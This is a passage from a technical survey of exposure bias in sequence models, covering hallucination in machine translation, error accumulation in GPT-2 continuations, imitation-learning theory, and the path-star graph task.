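Before this work, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, had argued that researchers overstated the harm from early mistakes. The usual evidence was that the right half of a translation is worse than the left half. If early mistakes caused this, a model that writes sentences from right to left should do worse on the left half. They trained such models and scored each half separately in BLEU:

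| Target language and direction of writing | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| German, left to right | 7.90 | 6.60 |
| German, right to left | 7.11 | 6.45 |
| Japanese, left to right | 7.90 | 8.70 |
| Japanese, right to left | 7.45 | 9.24 |

Which half is better depends on the language, not on the direction of writing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar. English and, less strictly, German tend to put the main element before its modifiers, which makes the left half more predictable. Japanese does the reverse, which makes the right half more predictable.

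They did find some error propagation. When they fed the English–Chinese model the reference prefix during testing, the first half of its output improved by 1.70 BLEU and the second half by 2.64. This probably overstates the effect of error propagation, since a reference prefix also gives the model information about which of several valid wordings the reference uses.

The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues used standard test sets, where Wang and Sennrich would also expect little harm. Comparing the two halves of a translation is also a poor way to detect hallucinations, because a translation that goes wrong at the first word is bad in both halves.

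Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, directly measured how much the model relies on the prefix. They used layerwise relevance propagation, which traces the score of the model's top token back through the network and divides it among the input tokens. The source's share and the prefix's share always add up to 1. The source's share is 1 at the first token, where there is no prefix, and falls as the translation grows.

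When the researchers replaced the prefix with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position, even when the false prefix was only one token long. The model trained with MRT kept the largest source share under such prefixes of any they compared. Models trained on more sentence pairs, up to 30 million, also relied more on the source.

### What the MRT comparison shows

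Minimum risk training (MRT) changes more than the prefixes the model trains on. It also scores whole sentences, lowers the probability of bad ones, and gives the model extra training. Wang and Sennrich report no control model with the same amount of extra teacher forcing, so their result can't separate these effects.

The best evidence that the prefixes themselves have an effect comes from another experiment by Voita and colleagues, which kept the teacher-forcing loss but replaced 10% of the target words in the training prefixes with random ones. This too raised the source's share of influence. Doing the same to the source sentences lowered that share when the model was given random prefixes. Training on imperfect prefixes therefore makes a model rely more on the source, although the experiment measured influence and not hallucinations.

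Other work suggests that the penalty is important, though Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) had doubted this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Rewarding a model's own translations according to their BLEU raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73, but giving every translation the same reward raised it to 30.72. They suspected that training only made already probable tokens more probable. They also proved that MRT in its usual form doesn't minimise the true expected penalty, because it compares each candidate only with the others in the sample.

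*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) repeated the test with a model moving to a new domain. Training the model on its own output with a constant reward, which gives no information about which outputs are better, added at most 0.1 BLEU, whereas MRT raised the score from 20.35 to 27.08. Ordinary teacher forcing on reference translations from the new domain reached 29.38, so where such references exist, training on them helps more than changing the loss.

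In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) tested two training losses on ALMA-7B-R, a translator built on the language model Llama-2. They collected its hallucinations on news text, drew 40 new translations of each source sentence from the same model, and paired each hallucination with the new translation closest in meaning to the source. They then trained the model on these pairs with teacher forcing on the good translation, with a preference loss that raised the good translation's probability relative to the hallucination's, and with both losses together.

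| Further training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.127% |
| Teacher forcing on the good translations | 0.078% |
| Preference loss only | 3.556% |
| Both | 0.005% |

The good translations were the model's own, so its own prefixes were present in every kind of further training. Teacher forcing on them helped a little on average but increased hallucinations in three of the five target languages. The large reduction came from adding the comparison with a bad output. (The preference loss alone failed almost entirely because of Russian, where about one translation in six became a hallucination.)

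MRT can also fix errors that have little to do with exposure bias. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, used medical abstracts in which English titles in square brackets often had no counterpart in the German text. Such pairs train a model to ignore part of the source. Given a bracketed title about work-related strain and sleep, their teacher-forced model produced only "Zusammenfassung" ("Summary"), while a variant of MRT translated the title. An improvement after MRT is therefore weak evidence about what caused the original fault.

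Exposure bias probably contributes to hallucination on unfamiliar text, but the comparison suggests its role is limited, since MRT removed only 17–21% of the out-of-domain hallucinations. MRT might have removed more if its candidate translations had not all been of medical sentences, where hallucinations are rare.

### Translators built on language models

Large language models are trained on far more text, so fewer domains are new to them. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated the five-domain test with Llama-2 models, each fine-tuned on one domain. These models beat encoder–decoder models both in and out of domain, but the gap between domains stayed large. Fine-tuning on the Koran instead of on law lowered scores on law text by up to 40 BLEU points. A larger version of Llama-2 narrowed the gap but did not close it. The errors were often milder than "Switches to paused". For example, the medical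 model translated "Tatort" ("crime scene") as "scene of the accident" but got most of the sentence right.

Complete hallucinations still occur. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave language models five example translations before each new sentence. In one case, the model Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word. The sentence it was supposed to translate influenced the output only about a quarter as much as that example did.

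Such failures are rare on news text. Tang and colleagues compared two systems and found that ALMA-7B-R, which is built on a language model, hallucinated on 0.127% of sentences, while NLLB-3.3B, a conventional encoder–decoder model, did so on 1.743%. This contradicts their own description of translators built on language models as more prone to hallucination. ALMA's rate varied from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese, and unusual input such as web addresses or quotation marks raised it in some languages. These rates are not comparable with the 33–35% that human raters found on out-of-domain text, because an automatic detector produced them and news is familiar text.

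*Synthetic Fluency* (2025), which examines words that language models invent when translating into Irish, describes hallucinations as still prevalent for languages with little training data. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) lists domain mismatch among the problems that persist despite continuing research. Neither Tang and colleagues nor *Salute the Classic* counted hallucinations across domains, so their results don't show how much of the problem found in 2020 remains.

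## GPT-2 text continuation: whether errors build up with length

Early mistakes have more room to damage later text when a model continues an encyclopedia article than when it translates a sentence, because it has only its prefix to go by and may write hundreds of tokens, while most translations are short and have to match a source. Two studies tested for this damage on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and reached opposite conclusions. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that continuing from its own prefixes harmed a model's output only a little, and that the harm did not grow with length. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that the errors of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, grew faster than the length of the text.

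### Real, self-generated and shuffled prefixes

If exposure bias harms a model's writing, the model should write better after real text than after its own. He et al. tested this by changing only the prefix. Their Transformer (not GPT-2) received the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, and wrote the next 20. The prefix was the real continuation, the model's own continuation, or the real continuation with its words shuffled. In an informal trial, they also used random words from the vocabulary as the prefix. After 120 random words, the model still wrote recognisable English, about a politician who "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot".

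The model sampled each token from its full probability distribution. Sampling only from the most probable tokens would have left fewer errors in the prefixes it generated and might have hidden any build-up with length.

One measure, EB-M, is the BLEU score of text written after real prefixes divided by the score of text written after prefixes of another kind. BLEU here measures overlap with 10,000 samples of real text. A ratio of 1.05 means that real prefixes raise the score by 5%. Under exposure bias, the ratio should be well above 1 and rise with the length of the prefix.

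BLEU ignores whether the new text fits the prefix, so the researchers added a measure that does not. EB-C compares the model's next-token distribution $Q$ with the true distribution $P$:

$$\text{EB-C}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{own prefixes}}\;d\left[P(\cdot\mid\text{prefix}),\,Q(\cdot\mid\text{prefix})\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real prefixes}}\;d\left[P(\cdot\mid\text{prefix}),\,Q(\cdot\mid\text{prefix})\right]}$$

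Here $d$ is a distance between distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but has a fixed maximum. Nobody knows the true distribution of Wikipedia text, so the researchers used a 16-layer Transformer, whose probabilities they could look up, as the true source. They sampled a complete training set from it and trained a 4-layer model on the samples. The smaller model was still a poor copy, with a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 84, against 24 for the source. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

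They also asked 130 crowd workers to rate continuations from 0 to 5 for quality and consistency with the preceding text. Every figure below is a ratio, where 1 means the prefix did no harm.

| Measure | Prefix | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M (BLEU) | Model's own | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| EB-M (BLEU) | Shuffled | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| EB-C (Jensen–Shannon) | Model's own | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
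| EB-C (Jensen–Shannon) | Shuffled | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |
| Human rating, quality | Model's own | 1.005 | 1.012 | 1.007 |
| Human rating, consistency | Model's own | 1.038 | 1.031 | 1.033 |

Prefixes written by the model itself lower its BLEU score by 0–4%, with no clear upward trend as length increases. Prefixes of 80 or 100 tokens gave similar results. BLEU is not very sensitive here, since even a prefix in random word order lowers the score by less than 10%. EB-C is much more sensitive, showing 87–89% more error after shuffled prefixes but only 1–3% more after the model's own. The consistency ratings probably overstate the harm, because the raters were judging how well a continuation fitted a prefix that was itself worse.

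He and colleagues then fed the model a shuffled prefix, let it generate text freely, and scored only what came after this gap. The longer the gap, the less the shuffled prefix harmed the scored text. They call this self-recovery. The published version, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), hypothesises that this is why errors do not build up, with the model drifting back towards ordinary text faster than its mistakes push it away.

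A ratio near 1 doesn't mean the text is good, since a model that chose every word without using the prefix would score exactly 1. ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, mostly scored below 1 on EB-C, which means it did better on its own prefixes than on real ones. Its developers still acknowledge that its text is worse than that of a teacher-forced model.

A made-up example shows how the ratio could be high. Suppose a language has two words, A and B, and its four two-word sentences are equally common. A model begins with A 90% of the time instead of 50%. Its prediction of the second word is off by 0.4 after A and exact after B. Its average error is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 after real first words and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 after its own, a ratio of 1.8. He and colleagues argue that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that predicts better after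 B has probably seen more sentences that begin with B, so it should also begin with B more often.

### The worst case for copying an expert

Arora and colleagues approached the question through imitation learning, the study of how machines can learn tasks from an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. A car trained this way may drift towards the edge of the road and then steer badly, because the human driver never drifted and the recordings therefore contain no examples of getting back.

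Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with text. The situation is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the reference. This lets researchers borrow a bound from imitation learning. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error per step on the expert's prefixes, and let the regret be its total error over $T$ steps on its own prefixes. Then

$$T\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{regret}\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon$$

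The left side describes a model whose mistakes don't make later ones more likely. It errs at the same rate, $\varepsilon$, on its own prefixes as on the expert's, so its total error is $T\varepsilon$.

For the right side, suppose that one mistake ruins everything after it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the short version of an argument by Ross and Bagnell. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the model is lost from then on and each lost step costs 1, that mistake costs $T-t+1$. The expected total is

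$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

There are $T$ terms, and none is larger than $\varepsilon T$, so the sum is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound runs from 0.1 to 10 errors per text. The sum is about 4.9, because an average mistake comes halfway through the text and ruins only the second half. With the same $\varepsilon$ and a length of 1,000, the bound would run from 1 error to 1,000, at which point every token is wrong.

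Neither side of the inequality always holds for language models. The left side fails when a model does better on its own prefixes than on real ones, as ScratchGAN did, because the total then falls below $T\varepsilon$. The right side holds only if the loss per step has a maximum.

The bound also does not determine how small $\varepsilon$ will be after training. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the worst case can occur, behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single demonstration. They did prove that error sometimes has to grow quadratically with length, but their proof covers learners that must memorise the right action separately for every situation, and so cannot generalise to situations missing from their data. In their worst case, the growth remains quadratic even if the learner can ask the expert for help during training, as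 in the algorithm DAgger.

### Error growth in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 WikiText-103 passages, up to a length of 512 tokens. To measure error on the model's own prefixes, they needed an oracle that could determine what should come next after any text, including text no person would write. They approximated it with another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on WikiText-103.

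The error at each step is the KL divergence between the oracle's next-token distribution and the model's. Summed over the model's own prefixes, this gives the regret. The excess error is the part that the model's average error on reference prefixes does not account for:

$$\text{excess error}=\frac{\text{regret}-T\varepsilon}{T\varepsilon}$$

The table gives the excess for six ways of choosing tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often. The repetition score measures repetition of four-token sequences, and the last column counts the different tokens in all the output.

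| Decoding | Excess error | Repetition | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 | 7,833 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 0.81 | 10,966 |
| Sampling | 39% | 0.19 | 23,729 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 | 25,225 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 | 26,251 |
| Sampling from the top 94% of probability | 49% | 0.22 | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 | 28,739 |

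Elsewhere, the paper gives the greedy figure as over 70%. One prompt was about a Confederate captain's attempt to run a blockade. Greedy decoding produced the sentence "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" and then kept repeating it.

Arora and colleagues call the growth of error near-quadratic because the excess rises almost in proportion to length. The term describes how the error grows with length, not how large it is. At 500 tokens, the upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ would mean an excess of 49,900%. An excess of 61% means 1.61 times the error of a model whose mistakes don't lead to further mistakes, which is very close to the bottom of the range. If the excess grows in proportion to length and reaches 61% at 500 tokens, going from 250 tokens to 500 multiplies the total error by about 2.5. It would double without accumulation and quadruple with fully quadratic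 growth.

GPT-2's errors accumulate by this measure, but a typical mistake falls far short of ruining the rest of the text. The theoretical upper bound is only a guide here, because the proof requires a measure with a maximum and the KL divergence has none.

### Why the two studies disagree

EB-C and excess error both divide the model's error on its own prefixes by its error on reference prefixes. An excess error of 39% is a ratio of 1.39. He and colleagues found ratios of 1.01–1.03 with the same decoding method, plain sampling, so the choice of decoding method can't explain the whole disagreement.

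Length explains part of the difference. He and colleagues stopped at about 100 tokens, whereas GPT-2 wrote up to 512. If the excess under sampling also grows steadily and reaches 39% at 500 tokens, the extra error at the 60th token would be around 9%. That is much closer to what they found, though still several times as large. The choice of distance probably explains some of the rest. When a model gives almost no probability to a token that the oracle expects, the KL divergence can become very large, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed a fixed maximum. A few very bad prefixes can therefore dominate the average KL divergence, but not the average Jensen–Shannon divergence.

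The oracle is the weakest part of the GPT-2 study. The measurement depends on it because human-written text cannot supply probabilities for what should follow a paragraph of nonsense. But the oracle was itself trained with teacher forcing, so after the fifth repetition of a sentence about a blockade, its probabilities are as much an extrapolation as those of the model being tested. If it also assigns a high probability to a sixth repetition, the measured error will be too small, and if its probabilities are erratic, the error could be too large.

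The oracle and the model also learned from different data. The tested GPT-2 was not fine-tuned on Wikipedia, so some of the error comes from the difference between general web text and encyclopedia text. As the continuation gets longer, the model may drift from the style of the prompt towards that of web text, and the measure would count this as accumulated error even if the writing remained good. In the synthetic experiment of He and colleagues, the model's training data came from the same source used to judge it, which removes this problem but makes the setting more artificial.

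The larger figures depend heavily on the decoding method. If the model in the two-word language begins with A 51% of the time, which is almost right, the ratio of its errors under sampling is 0.51 × 0.4 to 0.2, or 1.02. Under greedy decoding, it always begins with A, the word after which it predicts badly, and the ratio is 2. The training is the same in both cases, and the model's distribution is very close to the true one. The ratio rises because greedy decoding produces prefixes that are untypical even of the model's own distribution.

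Arora and colleagues reason that decoding doesn't change the error on reference prefixes, so the differences in their table must come from exposure bias rather than model quality. The premise is true, but the comparison can't separate exposure bias from the effects of the decoding method. For instance, a high temperature should take the text further from Wikipedia, yet it produced the least excess error in the table. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model from entering loops. That is plausible, but it makes repetition the main cause, which is a narrower problem than errors leading to more errors in general.

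These two studies suggest that sampled text loses little quality over its first hundred tokens. For longer text, the only evidence is the GPT-2 figures, which suggest that errors build up moderately but depend on a judge of doubtful reliability.

### Exposure bias as a failure of generalisation

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, doubts that exposure bias is a separate fault of teacher forcing. Training on reference prefixes follows directly from maximum likelihood and the chain rule, and a large enough model trained this way can match its training distribution. The difficulty is that a model must also give probability to some sentences missing from the training data, and some of those sentences may be bad.

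Schmidt therefore describes exposure bias as a failure to generalise according to some measure other than likelihood, which researchers usually leave unstated. Likelihood on test data cannot reveal the problem, because it penalises a model equally for giving probability to a malformed sentence and to a good sentence that happens to be missing from the test set. The GPT-2 study partly supports this. Across different lengths, log perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the error on reference prefixes (0.9997, a relationship that nearly holds by definition) but only weakly with the error per token on the model's own prefixes (0.40).

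If this view is right, remedies that alter the prefix work by regularisation, which makes it harder for the model to fit the training data too closely. In an experiment on a million sentences from books, Schmidt replaced 1% of the reference words with the model's own. The loss per sentence rose from 47.65 to 48.08 on training data and fell from 53.01 to 52.90 on test data, as normally happens with regularisation. This explanation also fits the captioning results of Bengio and colleagues, where even random words in the prefix helped. However, the improvement is very small, and it is in likelihood, which by Schmidt's own argument does not capture the problem.

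The two views suggest different remedies. If the prefixes cause the errors, the model needs to train on its own output, but if poor generalisation causes them, more data, a better architecture or stronger regularisation might work as well without any change to teacher forcing. Later theory supports the second possibility under stated conditions.

### When the model class contains the true source

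The quadratic bound takes the error per step as given and asks how bad the total could be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how bad it could be after training with the log loss, which is the loss that teacher forcing uses. They start with an expert who has exactly one correct action in each situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model falls short of the expert's reward by no more than

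$$\frac{8R\,\log\left(2|\Pi|/\delta\right)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training sequences, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and $R$ is the largest total reward that a sequence can earn. The length $T$ does not appear. With 10,000 sequences, a million candidates, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether each sequence has 100 tokens or 100,000. (For neural networks, which have infinitely many possible settings, another measure of complexity replaces the logarithm.)

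The proof is based on whole sequences instead of single steps. If the expert and the model run side by side, they follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether one follows the expert's prefixes or the model's. This removes the step that made the older bound larger by a factor of $T$. A disagreement can add at most $R$ to the loss, so the expected loss is at most $R$ times the chance of any disagreement. In the earlier example, the older argument added up 100 chances of 0.001 to get 0.1 for that chance. Foster and colleagues bound it directly from the number of training sequences. They can do this because teacher forcing minimises the log loss of the complete sequence and so fits the distribution of whole texts.

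The most important assumption behind the result is that one of the candidate models reproduces the expert exactly, which theorists call realizability. For a language model, this would mean that, with some setting of its weights, the model would produce every continuation with the same probability as the people who wrote the training text.

The reward must also be given for the sequence as a whole, as when a proof is marked right or wrong. If each token can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to length, though still not quadratically. Finally, the model must use the same parameters at every position, as a Transformer does. If each position had its own parameters, longer sequences would require learning more of them, so $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$ and the loss would again grow quadratically, as in the result that Rajaraman and colleagues proved.

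People can continue the same text with different words, so language needs the version of the theorem for experts who act at random. This version is weaker because its main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the loss takes four times as many sequences instead of twice as many. Length still adds no penalty when the total reward has a fixed limit, but when every token earns its own reward, the number of sequences needed can grow with $T^2$ in the worst case.

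Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, so a perfect copy was always possible. Imitators that controlled a simulated walking figure or played the Atari game BeamRider did about equally well across lengths from 50 to 500 steps. In the one language task, the imitator's losses rose with length. That task required a small network with GPT-2's architecture to complete strings of brackets so that each closed in the right order, as in "([])" but not "([)]".

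They explain this by the difficulty of the task, since longer strings require a more complex expert. To check, they measured the size of the expert's weights, a rough indicator of complexity, and found that it grew with length. The explanation is reasonable, but it shows how little the theorem guarantees in practice. Although length itself carries no penalty, longer texts are often harder to write, and the model then needs more data.

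### When it does not

No language model contains the true source of human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens in that case, which theorists call misspecification. A fair goal is then to do nearly as well as the best candidate. They write this as

$$D^2(\hat p,P)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{p\in\Pi}D^2(p,P)+\text{a term that vanishes with more data}$$

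where $P$ is the true distribution over whole texts, $\hat p$ is the trained model and $D$ is the Hellinger distance between distributions. The factor $C$ says how many times worse than the best candidate the trained model may be. For teacher forcing with the ordinary log loss, $C$ grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, and it can be infinite if some candidates give a probability of zero to things that do occur.

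An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1% of the training texts are poems and that there are only two candidate models. Model A loses 1 nat on every token of a poem but writes everything else perfectly. Model B loses 0.005 nats on every token of every text, including poems. For texts of 1,000 tokens, A's average loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 nats and B's is 5, so training selects B. But A is exactly right for 99 texts in 100, whereas B's small errors add up in all of them. For texts of 10 tokens, training would also select B, but its errors would total only 0.05 nats per text and hardly matter. Training therefore selects a model that gets worse as texts get longer, even though the best available model, A, is equally good at both lengths.

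Neither more data nor a better loss of the same type would help. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for any objective that adds up separate losses for each token, there are cases in which $C$ grows in proportion to length. The theorem has limited practical importance, because it covers models with separate parameters for each position, which Transformers do not have. Also, in the example that proves it, the best candidate's squared distance from the truth is $2^{-T}$. At 100 tokens, even 100 times that amount is far too small to notice. The poems show, however, that the log loss's own weakness does not depend on such tiny errors.

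The data do contain enough information to avoid the problem. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator keeps $C$ constant at any length. It compares each candidate with its strongest rival using the probabilities they give to complete texts, and it limits how much any one text can count. In the example, a poem of any length could count against A by at most 1, and A would win because of the other 99%. The method is impractical for real models because it has to search for each candidate's strongest rival while searching for the best candidate.

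A practical method that does nearly as well may not exist. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the dependence on length, even for a simple family of models with fixed features. For a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens at a time reduces the factor from about $T$ to about $T/K$, but its running time rises steeply with $K$.

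These statements describe the worst case, and He and colleagues' synthetic experiment shows that ordinary cases can be much milder. Their 4-layer model almost certainly could not represent its 16-layer source, and its perplexity was more than three times as high. Yet its error was only 1–3% higher on its own prefixes than on real ones, and the gap did not grow over the lengths they tested.

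## Path-finding in a graph: when seeing the answer prevents learning

Researchers studying exposure bias mostly assume that teacher forcing produces a model that predicts well after a correct prefix, and they study what happens once the model continues its own text. A model that errs on 1% of tokens has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, but it has still learned the task, and a program that checks its output and backtracks could get correct answers from it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) questioned the assumption by looking for a task on which teacher forcing fails during training, so that the model predicts badly even after a correct prefix.

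### A graph with two arms

Their path-star task uses a graph in which several separate arms leave one centre. The model receives the edges in random order, then the centre and the end node of one arm, and must write the path between them. In this invented example there are two arms:

- 17 → 52 → 8 → 31
- 17 → 40 → 63 → 25

The input lists the edges 8→31, 17→40, 63→25, 52→8, 17→52 and 40→63, and asks for the path from 17 to 31. The easy way to find it is to start at the end. The edge into 31 comes from 8, the edge into 8 comes from 52, and the edge into 52 comes from 17, so the answer is 17, 52, 8, 31. Under teacher forcing, the model has to make these predictions:

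| Reference prefix | Next node | Edges that leave the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 52 | 17→52 and 17→40 |
| 17, 52 | 8 | 52→8 |
| 17, 52, 8 | 31 | 8→31 |

After the first choice, the model can find each node by looking up the one edge that leaves the previous node, without knowing where the path is going. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model that uses the shortcut and guesses between the two arms has a loss of 0.69 nats on the first choice and almost none on the rest, so it has nothing more to learn from the later nodes.

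The first choice is hard to learn by itself because the model does no better than guessing until it can chain several backward steps correctly. One wrong step leads to an unrelated node, so a half-right method doesn't lower the loss. If each of four steps had 10 candidate operations, only one combination in 10,000 would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued, without a formal proof, that such a search takes exponential time under certain assumptions. They conceded that these assumptions may not hold for this task, because every step repeats the same operation, and a model inclined to reuse one operation would have only 10 to try. The case for the failure therefore depends on the experiments.

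### The test and three checks

For each shape of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. They trained a small GPT-style Transformer and a Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the Transformer) from scratch, and fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs, except those with 20 arms, which they struggled to fit. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about $1/d$ of the time for $d$ arms, the same rate as guessing.

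The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large. Path lengths include the centre.

| Graph | Guessing | Teacher forcing | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

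To check for the shortcut, the researchers started the answer with a random neighbour of the centre, which was often on the wrong arm. All three models followed that arm to its end in 96–100% of cases, whichever end node the question named, except on graphs with 20 arms, where they never did. That exception fits their trouble with the training data. Given the correct first node, the small Transformer was nearly always right, even on paths of 40 nodes, so the errors did not come from earlier mistakes accumulating along the path.

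Next, they removed the shortcut by hiding the reference prefix. In "teacherless" training, the same dummy token replaces each node of the answer in the input, but the loss still covers the full path. The model also generates from dummy tokens. GPT-2 Large solved most of the graphs this way, but the small Transformer solved only the simplest one and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the model could not fit even the training data. On the graph with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the end first, which suggests it had found the backward method.

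The last check reversed the path, so that the target in the example would be 31, 8, 52, 17. Only one edge leads into each node, so simple lookups solve the reversed task. Accuracy was above 96% on every graph except the one with 20 arms, where the two models trained from scratch scored zero. The models can therefore learn the backward steps if the reference output spells them out in order.

Predicting the first node alone gives the model too little signal to learn the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only that node, which removes the shortcut, it still just guessed. The later nodes could supply the missing signal, but the shortcut lets the model predict them without learning to find the path.

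### Whether the task or the supervision is at fault

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and suspected that the shuffled edge list caused it. In a decoder-only model, information moves only forward, so the model needs one rule for when 52→8 comes before 8→31 in the list and another for when it comes after. Frydenlund kept the edges within each arm in order, shuffled only the order of the arms, and put the question before the graph. Small decoder-only models then solved graphs with two to five arms in every run. However, this version is too easy because the first node always appears a fixed distance before the end node.

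No decoder-only model succeeded when the edges were fully shuffled, although Frydenlund proved that one could represent the solution. An encoder–decoder model trained by teacher forcing learned the task in some runs, at best 5 out of 11. In those runs, each batch contained the same graph with several different end nodes, which made it harder to fit the data using chance correlations. An encoder-only model succeeded in nearly every run, but it was trained to fill in randomly hidden nodes, so the previous node was often hidden and the shortcut unavailable.

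Frydenlund (2025) later found, in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, that decoder-only models can learn the task too. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training and put the question first. These two changes alone were not enough, but adding any one of several others made the task learnable, at least on small graphs.

One approach was to mask some of the reference nodes in the prefix or replace them with random ones. This resembles the captioning experiment in which random words replaced the model's own. Bachmann and Nagarajan had not expected scheduled sampling and related methods to help because, they argued, such methods depend on the model already predicting well after correct prefixes.

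Another change left the prefix intact but had the question name a random node on the arm. The answer was still the full arm. In the example, the question might name 52, 8 or 31, and the model would have to find the arm containing that node. Choosing the first node then takes zero, one or two backward steps, so the model can learn the steps one at a time. Training on graphs of different sizes worked for a similar reason.

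The shortcut was still available in these last two versions, so it can't be the whole cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that a model needs easier versions of the problem to learn from, and that the original task hides them by supplying too much of the answer. He also doubts that planning is the hard part. In one experiment, the model had to list each arm's first node beside its end node before writing the path. It put the first nodes in the right order but usually failed to match them with their end nodes, even though matching them involves no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task.

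In both accounts, the reference prefix makes the later nodes trivial to predict, so the model loses the examples that would have taught it to work backwards. The accounts differ on how common this problem is. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that it extends to story writing, where an author has to settle a plot's resolution before writing the conflict. Frydenlund expects most real tasks to contain easier versions of themselves.

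The later experiments show that decoder-only models can learn this task by teacher forcing, but the fixes are unreliable. None of them scaled to larger graphs, and Frydenlund tested graphs with no more than five arms. When the training set was fixed and the question came at the end, as in the original design, naming a random node worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

### Putting the future into the training data

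Researchers can also change the training data and keep teacher forcing as it is. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took half of the training examples and copied a later part of the answer to an earlier position, between two special markers. In the two-arm graph, the answer 17, 52, 8, 31 might become 17, [8], 52, 8, 31. The model then predicts 8 from the end node and 52 from 8, taking a single backward step each time.

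They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on 200,000 examples per graph. With ordinary training, it did no better than guessing. With the rearranged data, it solved every five-node graph, including the one with 20 arms, without writing the copied part first. On paths of 10 nodes, it still did no better than guessing unless it first wrote a subgoal of its own, which raised accuracy from 50% to 91%.

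### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the data and changes the loss. The network gets $k$ output heads, and head $m$ predicts the token $m$ places ahead:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_{\theta,m}\left(y^*_{t+m}\mid x,\,y^*_1,\dots,y^*_t\right)$$

With $k=1$, this is the ordinary loss up to a constant factor. With $k=2$, the model at node 17 has to predict both 52 and 8, and it can't find 8 by looking up an edge from 52, because 52 is not yet in the prefix. Training still uses reference prefixes. During generation, the model can use only the first head and write one token at a time.

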